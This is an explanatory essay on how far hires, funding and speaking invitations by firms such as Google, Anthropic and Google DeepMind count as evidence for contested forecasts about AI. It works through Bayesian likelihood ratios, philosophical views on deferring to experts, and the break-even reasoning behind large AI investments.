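# Institutional endorsement as evidence for contested claims about AI's future

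## What counts as an institution endorsing a claim about AI's future?

An institution endorses a claim about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) when it does something that other people interpret as support for the claim or for the person making it. It may hire a forecaster, fund a line of research or give a speaker an audience. The claims are mostly forecasts that informed people disagree about and nobody can check yet. The institutions include newspapers, universities, government agencies and especially AI firms, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because the definition depends on how others interpret an act, an institution can endorse a claim without meaning to. Google arguably did so in December 2012, when it hired the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

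### Kurzweil at Google

By then Kurzweil was known for predicting that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the "singularity" would follow by 2045. Writers disagree on what "singularity" means. Dowd (2014), in the New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, took it as the moment when computers overtake human brains. CSQ's magazine profile *Ray Kurzweil* took it as the merging of humans with AI. Those are different events, so it is unclear what an institution would be endorsing if it backed "the singularity".

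Google hired Ray Kurzweil for a narrow job. Kurzweil announced it on his own blog, and Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) reported that he would start on 17 December and work on machine learning and language processing. Silicon UK noted that Google had not yet given much detail about the role. According to CSQ, the job description was to "bring natural language understanding to Google", and the offer came from Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page had read Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* before publication. When Kurzweil asked him to invest in developing its ideas, Page answered, "Why don't you do it here at Google?"

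Reporters still connected the hire to Kurzweil's forecasts. Engadget ended its short notice by saying that computers might be as crafty as people by 2029 if Kurzweil was right. PhoneArena ran the half-joking headline *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close*. Motherboard's *Did Google Hire Ray Kurzweil to Produce Skynet?*, which refers to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, went furthest. Its writer mistook Kurzweil, a director of engineering, for the head of Google's whole engineering department, guessed that he and Google had discussed building a self-aware machine, and concluded that "Google believes the singularity is legitimately coming." In July 2014 Dowd left out the language work and called the job a "Manhattan project" to reach both of Kurzweil's dates.

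The science journalist John Horgan had rejected this kind of inference before Google hired Kurzweil. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he attacked a long New York Times article that, as he read it, implied the singularity should be taken seriously because smart, accomplished people believed in it. Kurzweil's admirers included Bill Gates, who had written blurbs for his books, and the investor Peter Thiel. Horgan replied that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that "their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible." He wanted people to judge the claims against the science. For instance, Kurzweil had argued that the brain is simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that research in neuroscience and genetics over the previous decade or two had revealed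 deeper and deeper complexity.

The comparison with religion has force because clever people hold faiths that contradict each other, so we would expect a doctrine to have some clever believers whether or not it was true. The comparison fits less well when a firm hires someone to work in its own field. When Google hired Ray Kurzweil in 2012, Larry Page was in a good position to judge whether language software was worth building, but he had no such advantage in judging Kurzweil's prediction of immortality.

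### Hiring, funding and platforming

People treat acts such as hiring, funding and platforming as endorsement. Funding covers investments, grants and gifts. Platforming means giving a person or a claim an audience through an invited talk, a publication or an official meeting.

Google reportedly funded Kurzweil's ideas before it employed him. Gelles (2009) reported in the Financial Times that Google and NASA were backing Singularity University, a new school for futurists headed by Kurzweil, and took this to show the "growing mainstream acceptance" of his views. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* credited the "Google-backed" school with lending the idea "a touch of academic rigor". Horgan described the same support as coming from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. A company's backing is easy to confuse with its founders' private enthusiasm, and these reports differ on which it was.

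Three recent hires stand out because their work concerns claims about AI that are at least as contested as Kurzweil's. In September 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, its first full-time employee for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. Fish told Transformer, in *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, that the job was to investigate "model welfare" and what companies should do about it, but stressed that Anthropic had no organisational view on the subject yet. Anthropic repeated the point in *Exploring model welfare* (2025), which announced a research programme. The firm said it remained "deeply uncertain" and saw no scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious, or even on how to approach the question.

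In the same statement, Anthropic cited a report in which "world-leading experts", including the philosopher David Chalmers, described consciousness in AI systems as a near-term possibility. Fish had worked on that report before joining Anthropic, and the company disclosed that it had supported an early project behind it. Anthropic's funding, its new employee and the report it cited were therefore not three independent endorsements of taking the idea seriously.

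In April 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advertised a job titled *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the researcher would study "what comes after" it, including the path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness, and the effect of AGI on the foundations of society. The wording presupposes that AGI will arrive, though a firm can plan for an event without being sure it will happen. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* suggested that the company was taking concrete steps for what comes after AGI, or was at least continuing to signal that it believed AGI achievable. The reporter added that critics see talk of AGI as useful marketing.

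Google DeepMind was still recruiting for such work in June 2026. Its *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) listed political institutions, law, economics and human relationships as topics, but no longer included machine consciousness. The firm may still have been interested in that topic, since the philosopher Henry Shevlin had started there a month earlier with consciousness as part of his job.

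Shevlin's title at Google DeepMind is "Philosopher". In his own announcement, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness*, he said the post covers machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for AGI. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that he kept his Cambridge post part-time. IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* took the hire as a sign that large technology companies no longer regard machine sentience as science fiction. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* noted that the political philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked at the firm since 2017, which weakens the idea of a sudden turn, although Shevlin's speciality was new in 2026.

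Shevlin's career also shows how all three acts can involve the same person. Shevlin's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a personal gift of $50,000 from Google in 2022 for work on language models and empathy, a speaking role at a Google workshop on AI consciousness and welfare, and then the job at Google DeepMind. If each act made the next more likely, as often happens, an outsider who counted these as three endorsements would be overcounting.

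Platforming is the easiest of the three to read too much into. In March 2026 Google DeepMind listed on its website a paper in which one of its scientists, Lerchner (2026), argues that a computer program can simulate experience but can never have it. On this view, if a system were ever conscious, the cause would be its physical make-up, not the program it ran. PPC Land (2026) reported Lerchner's explicit statement that the findings did not reflect his employer's views, but a 404 Media headline still presented the work as a Google DeepMind paper. Two months later the firm employed Shevlin, who thinks the evidence for "potentially consciousness" in AI is growing quickly. If employing researchers meant endorsing their views on machine consciousness, Google DeepMind would be endorsing both positions.

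### Four things an endorsement might support

A reader who learns of a hire, a grant or an invitation might take it as a reason to accept any of these conclusions:

- the claim is true;
- the claim deserves study, whatever the answer turns out to be;
- the person is able;
- the association is useful to the firm, because it brings in staff, customers, investors or attention.

An act can strongly support one of these conclusions without changing the support for the others. Anthropic asked readers to draw the second conclusion from its welfare programme and expressly did not draw the first. Tom McClelland, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, worries about the fourth. IBTimes UK quoted him warning that the AI industry could exploit the inability to prove consciousness to sell "a next level of AI cleverness".

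In Kurzweil's case, readers moved between these conclusions without noticing. Page's offer is decent evidence of Kurzweil's ability. Kurzweil had built the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people and the first optical character recognition that could handle any font, which was relevant experience for a job making computers understand text. The offer is also evidence that Page thought the book's ideas worth developing. Motherboard's writer called Kurzweil a brilliant engineer, then suggested that a famous futurist might help Google sell the public on implanted devices. A few paragraphs later, the article concluded that Google believes in the singularity, though its only support was a guess about a private conversation. Hiring Kurzweil doesn't establish that Google believes in the singularity, and Google's belief wouldn't establish that the singularity will happen, but PhoneArena's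 headline made both inferences.

Job titles prolong the confusion between an employee's views and the employer's after the news has faded. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, carried a press profile under the heading *Google's Ray Kurzweil predicts how the world will change*, which attached Google's name to Kurzweil's own forecasts. Writers also mention the job when covering subjects unrelated to it. In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, published in September 2026, Oreskovic (2026) introduced Kurzweil as a Google researcher and "AI Visionary" who was becoming an adviser to Subsense. The start-up hopes to link brains to computers with particles that people would inhale through the nose. It had raised $27 million, was running some experiments on mice, and showed its guests a non-working mock-up of a headset. Google had hired Kurzweil nearly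 fourteen years earlier to work on language, so his job there has no bearing on whether the particles will work.

### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

A few terms from probability make these differences easier to state. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Odds express the same judgement by comparing the probability that the claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

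Suppose a woman in a windowless office puts the chance of rain today at 20%. A colleague arrives with an umbrella. She knows that this colleague carries one on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds of rain rise from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a credence of 50%. A second colleague then arrives with an umbrella, but he carries one every day. His ratio is 1, so her credence stays at 50%. She has to know each colleague's habits to use the umbrella as evidence.

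Google would probably have hired Kurzweil in 2012 even if no singularity were coming by 2045, given what Page wanted and what Kurzweil could do. The likelihood ratio for the singularity claim is therefore not far above 1. The ratio is much higher for the claim that Page took language understanding seriously, because a chief executive with no interest in the subject would have had little reason to make the offer. Horgan's remark about Catholics and Buddhists amounts to saying that a belief can attract clever people whether or not it is true.

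### Near-term forecasts and claims nobody can check

How much an endorsement counts as evidence also depends on the claim. CSQ printed a list of Kurzweil's projections, which range from testable to nearly meaningless. He projected that computers would make their own art and music by 2019, that AI would reach human level by 2029, and that nanomachines would commonly assemble food by 2049. By 2099, beings would merge and separate so constantly that nobody could say how many people there were. 2019 has passed and 2029 is close. Most people now alive will not live to see 2099, and it is hard to say what observation would count against the projection for that year.

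A forecast with loosely defined terms can't be checked, even if its date is near. 404 Media cited a report that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in a 2023 document as a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a system that fails at much of what people do could count as AGI, while one that can do all of it could fall short.

Anyone who backs a checkable forecast risks being proved wrong, and over time others can consult the record. Kurzweil cited his own record when he announced his job at Google. He recalled saying in 1999 that self-driving cars and phones that answer questions were about a decade away, said people had called this unrealistic, and looked forward to making the next decade's "unrealistic" visions real. Whatever his overall accuracy, even a good record with phones and cars would be thin support for his hope, which Horgan took from the Times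 article, of living for hundreds of years and bringing his dead father back to life. Such a record shows some sense of how fast electronics advances, but those hopes depend on biology and on whether a reconstruction of a dead man would be that man.

Machine consciousness is harder still, because no agreed test could show a backer to be wrong. Some claims about it can still be worded so that they can be checked. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Shevlin, identified as in-house philosopher at Google DeepMind, expected that a large share of researchers, perhaps most, would come to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. A survey could test that prediction, but not whether the researchers are right. Fortune also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that "AIs are not conscious."

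## How can someone else's backing be evidence that a claim is true?

Someone's backing is evidence for a claim if they would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this idea into arithmetic. Its odds form is the multiplication of old odds by likelihood ratio that the umbrella example used. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E:

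P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

### A hire as evidence

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match people at most intellectual work by a certain date. A firm then hires a well-known advocate of that forecast. The reader thinks the firm was 60% likely to do this if the forecast is true and 40% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying the reader's original odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. The reader's probability for the forecast therefore rises to one in seven, or about 14%.

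Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the forecast is true in 100, and the firm makes the hire in 60 of those. The forecast is false in the other 900, and the firm makes the hire in 360 of those. Only 60 of the 420 hires happen when the forecast is true, because the reader thought false forecasts were much more common to begin with.

If the firm had decided against the hire, the ratio would have been 40/60 and the reader's credence should have dropped to about 7%. Newspapers seldom report that a company decided not to hire a futurist, so readers mostly hear the evidence that raises their credence.

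If the firm had a 60% chance of making the hire whether or not the forecast was true, the ratio would be 1, as it was for the colleague who carries an umbrella every day. The reader's credence would then stay at 10%, however famous the firm is. A famous firm's hire is stronger evidence only if the ratio is higher for that firm, perhaps because its staff know more. Raising the reader's credence from 10% to 50% would take a ratio of 9, such as a 90% chance of the hire if the forecast was true and a 10% chance if it was false.

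The reader has to estimate the 60% and the 40%, because nobody can look them up. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which the backer is an expert stating an opinion.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. He listed five sources of evidence:

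- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who judge how expert someone is, including the formal credentials they award;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. But a novice can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a quick and polished manner is poor evidence. For example, in the dispute over whether the genome shows that the brain is simple, a novice can see that Horgan answered Kurzweil but would struggle to say who was right about the neuroscience.

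Agreement among experts adds less evidence when they copy one another. Credentials show that established authorities were satisfied that someone understood a field's methods. A doctorate in machine learning is a good credential for building AI systems, but examiners don't award it for predicting when AI will reach a given milestone. Being hired by an AI firm has the same limitation. A forecaster's interests, such as whether their pay depends on the forecast, are often easier for a layperson to discover.

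Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether that was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have some special knowledge without understanding what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

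Track records are hard to use for long-range AI forecasts, because most of these forecasts have not come due. "Human-level AI by 2029" is also close to a yes-or-no question, so if enough forecasters name different years, one of them will be right by luck. Forecasts about what AI models will be able to do next year come due quickly enough for a layperson to check. For AI, the most usable of Goldman's sources are therefore records on short-range forecasts and information about experts' interests, though neither is much direct evidence about 2045.

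The philosopher Neil Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He agrees that these are the right things to look for, but argues that applying them well already takes expertise. A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. Scientists properly rely on one another all the time, so only someone who knows a field can tell when its members do so too much. In long-running disputes, both sides accuse each other of bias, and both have people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaign against climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

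Levy also doubts that novices can interpret track records. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, anyone can see that an AI firm can build a working chatbot, but this shows much less about its forecasts for 2035. Levy argues that people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so the criteria give little help to people who started out trusting the wrong sources.

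Levy's argument that an easily read track record would already have settled the dispute works less well for forecasts, since people still argue about 2029 partly because it hasn't happened yet. His wider point also depends on how much the novice is trying to do. A reader with a credence of 10% who can't tell whether a hire has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or 2 will end up somewhere between 12% and 18%, which is a tolerable error. If the ratio could be either 1.2 or 20, the reader could end up anywhere from 12% to 69% and needs an expert's help.

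### Does authority matter once you know the arguments?

A reader who can follow the arguments may not need to choose an authority. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) claims that someone who fully knows the arguments can learn very little more from the standing of the person making them.

One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change your estimate. Yudkowsky's example is a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that the sprinkler is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because night affects the pavement only by making the sprinkler more likely to be running.

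He thinks expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it. Experts come across those arguments, and the arguments lead them to believe the claim. The chain therefore runs from truth to arguments to expert belief. Someone who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards along the whole chain, while someone who has the arguments can start from the middle:

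P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

One reader commented that we could equally say authority screens off argument. Another replied that evidence often changes what experts believe, but never the other way around. That reply is weaker for forecasts about AI, because a firm that believes a forecast may help make it come true.

Yudkowsky's related post *Hug the Query* applies the idea to the Wright brothers. On reputation alone, the physicist Lord Kelvin is a better authority than two bicycle mechanics on whether their plane will fly. Reputation matters much less to someone who can follow both sides' calculations, and the calculations hardly matter to someone who has watched the plane take off. Similarly, Kurzweil had published his case for the singularity before Google hired him. A reader able to judge that case could learn little from Larry Page's job offer, unless Page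 knew something that wasn't in the published case.

Yudkowsky adds the qualification that the listener must be able to understand the arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". A better authority is also more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, so he would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. He also gives global warming as an example of a subject with so many relevant observations that laypeople would do better to choose an authority than to check the evidence on their own.

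The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that experts rarely give a full technical case to people who can follow it, and that the arguments they do give are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. If so, the expert's belief is still evidence, because it also reflects the unstated reasons, some of which may be impossible to put into words. Another commenter, Bob Unwin, pointed out that mathematicians can be quite sure a statement is true long before they can sketch a proof, and that an outsider couldn't retrace their reasoning without doing much of the same mathematics.

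A researcher who has trained many models may sense that a method is about to stop working before being able to explain why, so the hunches of people who build AI deserve some weight. Mathematicians learn which of their hunches to trust because proofs later confirm or refute them, but nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasts for 2045.

### Does a judgment replace the evidence behind it?

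In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), the philosopher Brian Weatherson examines the reverse of Yudkowsky's principle. It holds that once a rational person has made a judgment from some evidence, the fact that they made it screens off the evidence. This has some appeal because evidence may matter only as a way of reaching a judgment, just as a suspect's fingerprints may matter to a detective only as a sign that the suspect was at the scene. Once the detective knows the suspect was there, the fingerprints are no longer needed. The principle also stops people from counting the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the judgment they based on it, although Weatherson notes that the rival view, on which evidence screens off judgments, prevents this too.

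His main objection is that the principle leads to a regress. If the judgment replaces the evidence, the person has to judge what that judgment shows. That second judgment should replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on until no evidence is left.

A defender could answer that rational people make only judgments that survive this sort of reflection. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who is slightly overconfident and knows it. When the fan's credence is x, the reasonable credence is

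y = x + sin(2πx)/50

so that 75%, for example, should have been 73%. The only credences this formula leaves unchanged are 0%, 50% and 100%. The fan knows that the home team is much stronger today, and that stronger teams usually win but sometimes lose. It would be absurd to make the fan choose between those three numbers.

The defender could instead stop the regress after the first judgment. Weatherson finds this arbitrary and thinks it is more natural to stop at the evidence itself. If a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, even someone who sometimes gets simple sums wrong should believe it holds four pieces of fruit.

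Weatherson gives the example of Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors tend to be too cautious by that point, and Helen knows this. She is an exception, but has no reason to think so. She concludes that a patient should probably have 100 micrograms of a certain drug, but there is a real chance that the drug would do harm, which further tests could rule out. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she should allow for the usual excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good medical practice, because she still has evidence that the drug might be harmful.

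The cases of the baseball fans and the doctors are evidence against dropping a serious objection to a forecast on the assumption that Google considered it before hiring the forecaster. They don't show that an outsider who lacks the evidence should ignore an expert's verdict, because the fans and doctors can see the evidence themselves.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what a layperson should do with their own reasons after hearing from an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) is about when people should defer to AI systems, but it describes two views that others developed for human authorities. On the replacement view, or preemptionism, which Zagzebski has defended, the authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. On the total evidence view, which Lackey and others hold, you should add the verdict to your reasons and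 weigh everything together.

The main argument for replacement is that if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. Suppose that on a series of yes-or-no questions the authority is right 90% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 42% of the questions, and the authority is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A layperson who always follows the authority will be right 90% of the time, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 75% of the time.

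A defender of the total evidence view can accept all of this. The layperson's opinion, properly weighed, is never strong enough to override the authority's, but it does help the layperson judge how likely the authority is to be right. The authority is right 93% of the time when the two agree and 86% of the time when they don't, and a layperson who discards their own opinion can't tell these cases apart. Total evidence is therefore the better policy for someone who can weigh their own opinion properly. Someone who habitually overrates it might do better with replacement.

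Lange prefers the total evidence view for other reasons too. Authorities can overlook something the layperson knows, and people who have given up their own reasons may be unable to notice that they are trusting a bad authority. He would have people defer by default to an AI system with a well-established advantage, except in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
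- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated error;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the person has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

If the same conditions apply to AI firms, their long-range forecasts fail at least the first. Firms have shown that they can build AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting when AI will transform society.

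The philosopher Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains why someone might deserve deference in one respect and not in another. When his local weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, he does too. He is deferring to her information, since she knows everything he knows about the weather and more, and also to her judgment, meaning how she forms opinions from that information. Elga calls someone he treats in this way an "expert". If P is his own probability function and P′ is hers, then for any claim H about the weather:

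P(H | she has P′) = P′(H)

These two kinds of deference can come apart. If the forecaster is drunk, she may have excellent information and draw poor conclusions from it. Or she may be sober but lack a fact that Elga has. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. He calls someone treated in this way a "guru", and where X is the extra information:

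P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X)

Complete deference of either kind is rarely right. Elga would conclude that the forecaster was crazy if she became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow.

An AI firm may have information that outsiders lack, such as results from models it hasn't released. That is a reason to listen to its staff about what the next model will do, but not to share their judgment about how quickly hospitals or courts will change. Some readers also have information the firm lacks. An engineer who knows that new data centres will wait years for a connection to the electricity grid, for example, should ask what the firm would forecast if it knew that too.

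### Is expert opinion weak evidence?

All these views assume that expert opinion is at least somewhat more accurate than guesswork. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, denies this, restating an argument he first made in 2013:

1. Arguments from expert opinion are weak unless the fact that an expert judges something to be true makes it significantly more likely to be true.
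2. Studies of expert performance show that it does not.
3. Therefore, arguments from expert opinion are weak.

To support the second premise, Mizrahi cites work such as Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and takes the studies to show that experts' opinions are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi also points to the pundits who misjudged the Brexit vote.

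In 2018 the philosopher Botting replied. By Mizrahi's account, Botting set out to attack the first premise by arguing that an expert's word can be a strong reason to believe something tentatively even when it doesn't justify believing it outright. Botting also argued that experts who do no better than novices may still do better than chance. Mizrahi answers that Botting has confused how firmly a person believes a conclusion with how well the premises support it. On the second point, he says that novices know nothing about the subject and must guess, which gives them an even chance of being right, so experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance.

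Botting is right about chance. Guessing gives an even chance only when there are two equally likely answers, and someone who guessed which of tens of thousands of medicines to prescribe would nearly always be wrong. Laypeople also often know something about a subject. On the first point, Botting and Mizrahi are partly talking about different things. An expert opinion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 justifies moving from 10% to 14%, so it is a reason to believe the claim slightly more, as Botting says. But the claim is still much more likely to be false than true, which is why Mizrahi would call the argument weak. Mizrahi's second premise can't hold for every field, since astronomers can predict eclipses. Long-range forecasts about AI are more like political punditry, where experts get slow and ambiguous feedback.

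### From an expert's opinion to a company's act

An expert who says "there's a 50% chance of this by 2029" gives listeners a number to consider, but a company that hires someone doesn't. When Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to study AI welfare, a reader who wanted to adopt Anthropic's credence in AI consciousness would have found no figure. It is also not always clear whose judgment a hire reflects. Larry Page made the offer to Kurzweil, and others at Google may have disagreed with him about the book.

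A company that hires someone also gives no arguments for that person's claims. A reader who wants arguments has to look in the person's own work, and once they understand it, they have less to learn from the hire. The reader can still use track records, as Goldman suggests, but a company's hiring record is mostly evidence of how well it picks people. If Google has often hired good engineers, that is a reason to think Kurzweil was a good engineer.

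The biggest difference is that an act adds another link to Yudkowsky's chain, which then goes from truth to arguments to the beliefs of a company's leaders to the company's actions. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the leaders would believe a forecast if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If they sincerely say they believe it, the likelihood ratio is 1.75, and a reader who thought the forecast was 10% likely should raise that to about 16%.

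Now suppose they say nothing but hire the forecast's best-known advocate, who is also a good engineer. They would do this with a probability of 60% if they believed the forecast and 50% if they didn't. The probability of the hire is then

- if the forecast is true: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%
- if the forecast is false: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 54%

The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which should raise the reader's probability that the forecast is true from 10% to 10.5%. As long as the forecast's truth affects the hire only through the leaders' beliefs, the hire can't be stronger evidence than those beliefs would be. A reader who already knew for certain what the leaders believed would learn nothing more about the forecast from the hire.

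## What does a hire, an investment or an invitation show about a firm's beliefs?

Outsiders usually have to infer what a firm's leaders believe from what the firm does. Economists call this revealed preference. A woman who pays $5 for a lottery ticket reveals that the ticket is worth at least $5 to her, but she may think she will almost certainly lose. Similarly, a firm may pay for an AI project that its leaders think will probably fail, because a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify spending a lot of money.

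### The break-even probability

Suppose a firm can spend an amount C on a project that will pay V if some vision of the future is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the firm gives the vision a probability p, its expected gain is pV − C, which is positive whenever

p > C/V

If the project costs $1 billion and might pay $50 billion, it breaks even on average at a 2% chance of success. A firm that cares only about expected profit should fund it even if it thinks the vision is 97% likely to be wrong. The investment therefore shows only that the firm puts the chance above 2%.

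Suppose a reader thinks the firm's estimate is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 40%. The investment rules out 1% but leaves 5% and 40% equally likely. The reader's average guess rises from about 15% to 22.5%, but the reader still can't tell whether the leaders believe the claim or are gambling on a long shot.

A firm also needs less confidence to justify spending when the possible payoff is larger. Spending $1 billion on a product that could earn $2 billion makes sense only if the firm thinks the chance of success is better than even. If the product could earn $1 trillion, the same spending makes sense at any chance above 0.1%. Spending is therefore better evidence that a firm believes in a modest product than that it believes in a singularity.

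Two refinements push the threshold in opposite directions. Even if the vision is right, the firm may fail to profit from it. If it expects to win the $50 billion only a quarter of the time, the average payoff is $12.5 billion and the threshold rises to 8%. On the other hand, the project may be worth something even if the vision is wrong. If S is that fallback value, the condition becomes

p > (C − S)/(V − S)

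A data centre built for superintelligence can also run ordinary cloud software. If the firm could recover $800 million of the original $1 billion that way, the threshold drops from 2% to about 0.4%. If it could recover the whole cost, it should build even if it gives the vision no chance.

A hire costs far less than a data centre. A researcher on machine consciousness might cost a firm $1 million a year. If the firm thinks the work could save it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers should AI systems turn out to be conscious, the hire is worth the money at any probability above 0.1% that AI systems are conscious.

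### Fear of a rival

So far the firm has lost nothing by staying out. In practice a rival might get there first and take some of its existing business. If the vision is right and the firm hasn't invested, let its loss be L. Investing now beats staying out whenever

p > C/(V + L)

With the same $1 billion cost and $50 billion prize, a possible loss of another $50 billion halves the threshold to 1%.

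The heads of Google and Meta have both described their spending in roughly these terms. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He added that the infrastructure would be useful to Google even if it built too much, and that usefulness is S, the fallback value. Quartz reported that he also told the BBC that the industry can "overshoot" and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the bubble burst.

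In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). If superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has built too slowly, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology (quoted in Windows Central).

This reasoning can favor building fast even if superintelligence within three years is quite unlikely, so it doesn't imply a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by then. Suppose building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence doesn't come, and building slowly costs Meta $1 trillion if it does. Building fast is the better bet whenever the probability of superintelligence exceeds 200/1,200, or about 17%. The $1 trillion is invented, and a larger figure would lower the threshold.

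### The size of the bill

The best argument for treating investment as evidence is that the sums have become enormous. A chief executive can talk about AGI for nothing, whereas data centres cost shareholders money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital expenditure of four firms, meaning what they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year were:

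| Firm | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

For comparison, Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, put its own spending in 2022 at about $31 billion.

The spending has also hurt these companies. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its bills and investments, had fallen over a year from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, wiping out $500 billion of market value, although worries about its search business contributed. Leaders who keep building despite this probably expect something in return.

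The economists Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment data to estimate AI's effect on economic growth. They argue that the biggest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. In their model, the AI sector occasionally has a sudden boom in productivity. One boom has to multiply the sector's productivity by about 2.7 to account for firms' actual and projected investment from 2024 to 2027. The model then yields 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative economic growth by 2030.

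That range is wide because the spending determines the size of a boom but not how many more will follow. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in each of two later years, a figure they chose so that their scenarios would cover the industry's varied forecasts. The high end of the range is therefore not independent support for those forecasts.

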